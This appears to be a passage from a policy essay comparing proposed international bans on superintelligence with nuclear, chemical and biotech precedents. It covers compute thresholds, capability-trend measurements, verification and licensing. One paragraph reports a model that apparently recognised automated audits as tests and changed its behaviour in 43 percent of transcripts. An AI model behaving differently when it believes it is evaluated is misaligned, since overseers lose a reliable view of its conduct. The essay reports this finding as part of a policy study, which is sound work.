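Klyman and Piliero argue that nothing in AI corresponds to the sharp boundary between civil and military nuclear programmes. A model that helps scientists make drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. But the nuclear boundary is less sharp than they suggest. They say reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but Japan built its reprocessing plants for a civilian power programme. Enriching uranium for ordinary reactor fuel is also nearly two-thirds of the work of enriching it for a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has mostly held despite this overlap.

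Most AI proposals would also ban certain systems regardless of use, so regulators would not have to separate good uses of a model from bad ones. The harder problem is that the general ability customers pay for is also part of what makes a system dangerous. One response is to make permitted systems easier to recognise. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests building limits into chips, such as a ceiling on operations or on how many chips can work together, though it acknowledges that some of these mechanisms are not ready to use.

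A second difference is that people can copy and modify a model's weights after release. Klyman and Piliero point out that further training can remove a model's safeguards easily and cheaply. This is why Vermeer treats the failed controls on encryption as a warning for AI.

The best way to stop a dangerous model from spreading is to forbid training it. AI Impacts argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than proliferation, because inventing something takes a rare combination of skills, money and institutions that copying it does not. But each failure of such a ban would be much more serious than a breach of the nuclear treaty, which survived North Korea's bomb, because a superintelligence might be impossible to recall once published. People could also improve a legal model after its release, much as they convert legal pistols into illegal weapons, so the limit on training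 would have to be set well below the level considered dangerous.

The most serious difference between AI and the precedents is demand. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers, but AI is useful in almost every industry and in war. AI Impacts argued in 2023 that policymakers did not know whether advanced AI would deliver its promised economic benefits, and that the promises resembled the hype around other technologies. That objection is weaker now that AI can do long stretches of skilled work.

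*Can a technology really be stopped?* gives a better answer, which is that people want medical advances and useful tools, and they could have these without superintelligence. If so, tool AI might do for a ban on superintelligence what substitutes for CFCs did for the Montreal Protocol. The comparison works for a hospital that needs a program to read scans, but less well for a company or an army that wants to be slightly ahead of its competitors, because a model just over the limit would always be more useful to it than one just under. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a treaty could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI. This might persuade countries with little AI of their own, but the leading developers need such help less.

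### Thresholds that go out of date

A bomb needs about the same enrichment level today as it did in 1945, but AI capabilities change within months. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures these capabilities with a time horizon, based on how long tasks take human experts. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert an hour.

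The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the horizon had reached as much as 27 hours for public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. That rate is a tenfold increase each year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's separate finding that nothing in sight would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further.

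Treaties usually change much more slowly. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months after the Salisbury attack to bring Novichok agents under the strictest schedule. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would grow about 180-fold in that time.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon at any one moment. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law set its limit at 24 hours, a system measured at that limit might have a true horizon anywhere from about 10 to 55 hours.

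Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore limit computation and have an expert panel revise the limit often. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the Act's thresholds without full parliamentary approval. The panel could lower the limit when a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests but used less computation.

This method avoids a weakness of AI benchmarks. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test scores can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. An inspector can use an enrichment level to calculate how much work remains before a country has weapons-grade uranium. The panel would not need that precision, because it would only have to know whether the newer model did as well as the older one.

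A computing limit would also go out of date more slowly under a ban than METR's figures suggest. Part of the recent progress comes from larger training runs, which the ban would stop. AI Impacts expects algorithms to improve much more slowly too, because money and talented people would move to other industries.

Even slow improvement would eventually be a problem. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the figure in MIRI's draft treaty, would have to fall to about 10²¹ after ten years to keep out the same systems. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about a month, and AlphaFold 2 needed about three times as many. By then the ban would cover harmless scientific models, and inspectors would have to account for individual chips instead of large data centres.

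Some opponents conclude that a permanent ban would need a worldwide police state. AI Impacts quotes Matthew Barnett saying this, but also reports his view that ordinary regulation might sustain a 50-year pause. The example above suggests that even 50 years could be difficult unless governments also restricted research on algorithms. A limit on computing power looks much more suitable for a pause of several years, or perhaps a decade or two.

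### A danger nobody has seen

The American test in New Mexico and the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what a nuclear weapon was. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and developers may not recognise it as they build it. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that tests for dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. *Can a technology really be stopped?* adds that there may be no "warning shots", meaning smaller disasters that would prompt governments to act.

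Biologists have paused research before they knew how dangerous it was. In the 1970s, some feared that genetically engineered microbes might cause cancer. Vermeer recounts that a committee of scientists recommended a voluntary worldwide moratorium on certain experiments, and that all laboratories observed it. In 1975, about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could resume with restrictions. But the moratorium was short, and Vermeer attributes its success partly to a small research community that broadly agreed on the risks. AI researchers have no such agreement about the risks of AI.

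Even a finished model can be harder to inspect than uranium because, unlike uranium, it can react to being measured. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and act on that belief in 43 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits.

AI meets the condition about scarce inputs only for the largest training runs, and probably not forever. It does not meet the condition about weak demand, and won't unless the major governments come to believe that they could not control superintelligence. The third premise is therefore plausible in its weaker version, that governments could make AI meet the conditions for some years. Whether they would depends on politics, and can't be inferred from earlier bans.

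### The debate over the nuclear analogy

Most of the scholarly argument about precedents concerns nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with countless uses, that private companies lead its development, and that countries do not agree on its risks as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Vermeer thinks the public may never fear AI as it fears nuclear technology, whose dangers people have seen in pictures of destroyed cities and the Chernobyl accident.

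Much of the criticism is about institutions. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have cited the IAEA as a model. AI Frontiers objects that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Hatz finds similar doubts in the academic literature, where many authors would combine functions from several agencies rather than copy one.

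AI Frontiers also argues that owning even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a good argument against treating all AI like nuclear weapons. But AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence, which the proposed bans target, might give its first owner a lasting advantage. If it did, the nuclear comparison would be closer, though governments would also have more reason to cheat on a ban.

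Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that most of its uses don't depend on close similarity. One use is as a source of concepts. Nuclear strategists developed the idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Some AI strategists have adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI facilities deters each country from trying to dominate through superintelligence.

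In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Supporters of an AI ban face a similar difficulty, because a limit that leaves existing models in use would also keep the current leader ahead. Hatz thinks the plan can still make ambitious proposals for AI seem less outlandish, because governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology.

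This defence is sound but does little for the argument from precedent, because a useful concept or a warning does not show that a ban would work. The nuclear precedent supports that conclusion only if AI resembles nuclear technology in the respects that made the nuclear ban work. The main resemblance the defenders still claim is a physical input that governments could control. Hatz cites *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* for the view that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear treaties if governments focus on chips and prepare early. Hatz also reports that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that a leak of trained weights has no nuclear equivalent.

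Vermeer argues that the best analogy depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs great resources and equipment that governments can monitor, a structure like the nuclear one may suit it. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely accessible, genetic engineering is the better model, and governance would rely more on norms among researchers. The falling cost of training suggests that AI could start in the first category and move to the second.

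### Ban now, regulate uses or license developers

Supporters of an immediate ban think the danger is too great to wait for a better understanding of AI. MIRI's proposed treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would leave existing models in use. *Can a technology really be stopped?* likewise proposes keeping ChatGPT and allowing medical AI under supervision, as long as it avoids "dangerous generality". How much else could continue would depend on how well inspectors could check that nobody was using chips to develop more capable AI.

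If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, a ban with only a one-in-three chance of holding is still worth attempting. The case for an immediate ban therefore depends much more on the size of the danger than on the record of earlier bans. The main risk of a ban is that it would stop the most careful developers and leave the work to those willing to break the law.

Others would slow development instead. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown". This would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. AI Frontiers' article of August 2026 argues that the two countries could check compliance without new technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. Such audits are simpler than redesigning chips, but Pfizer's reaction to Russian visitors suggests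 that companies would resist them. Wasil and colleagues expect countries to accept more transparency if they think the risk is greater.

People who want to regulate only the uses of AI do not need the argument from precedent. AI Frontiers points out that governments already regulate most activities in which people might use AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, and proposes strengthening the bodies that do so. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements that restrain what countries do with a technology they all have. Their examples include the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited dangerous manoeuvres by American and Soviet ships, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking.

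Rules on how AI is used suit fraud, propaganda and unsafe medical software, and they would keep useful models available. They are much less suited to loss of control, because the harm could come from a system acting against its users' wishes. The hacking pledge is also a discouraging example, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

Licensing falls between these positions. Hatz describes proposals modelled on the regulation of nuclear power and aviation, under which an AI developer would have to show beforehand that certain risks were below a set level. Under licensing, legislators do not have to define superintelligence in advance, because a regulator can judge each project on its evidence and change the requirements as the technology changes. The studies Hatz reviews are fairly optimistic about this approach.

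Nuclear regulators can rely on decades of experience with reactors, but nobody has comparable experience with AI systems more capable than people. If developers could not produce convincing evidence of safety, an honest regulator would have to refuse every application, and licensing would become a ban. A lenient regulator might approve a dangerous system because nothing had gone wrong so far. A country's licences also bind only the developers within its reach, so without an international agreement a company could move its training runs abroad.
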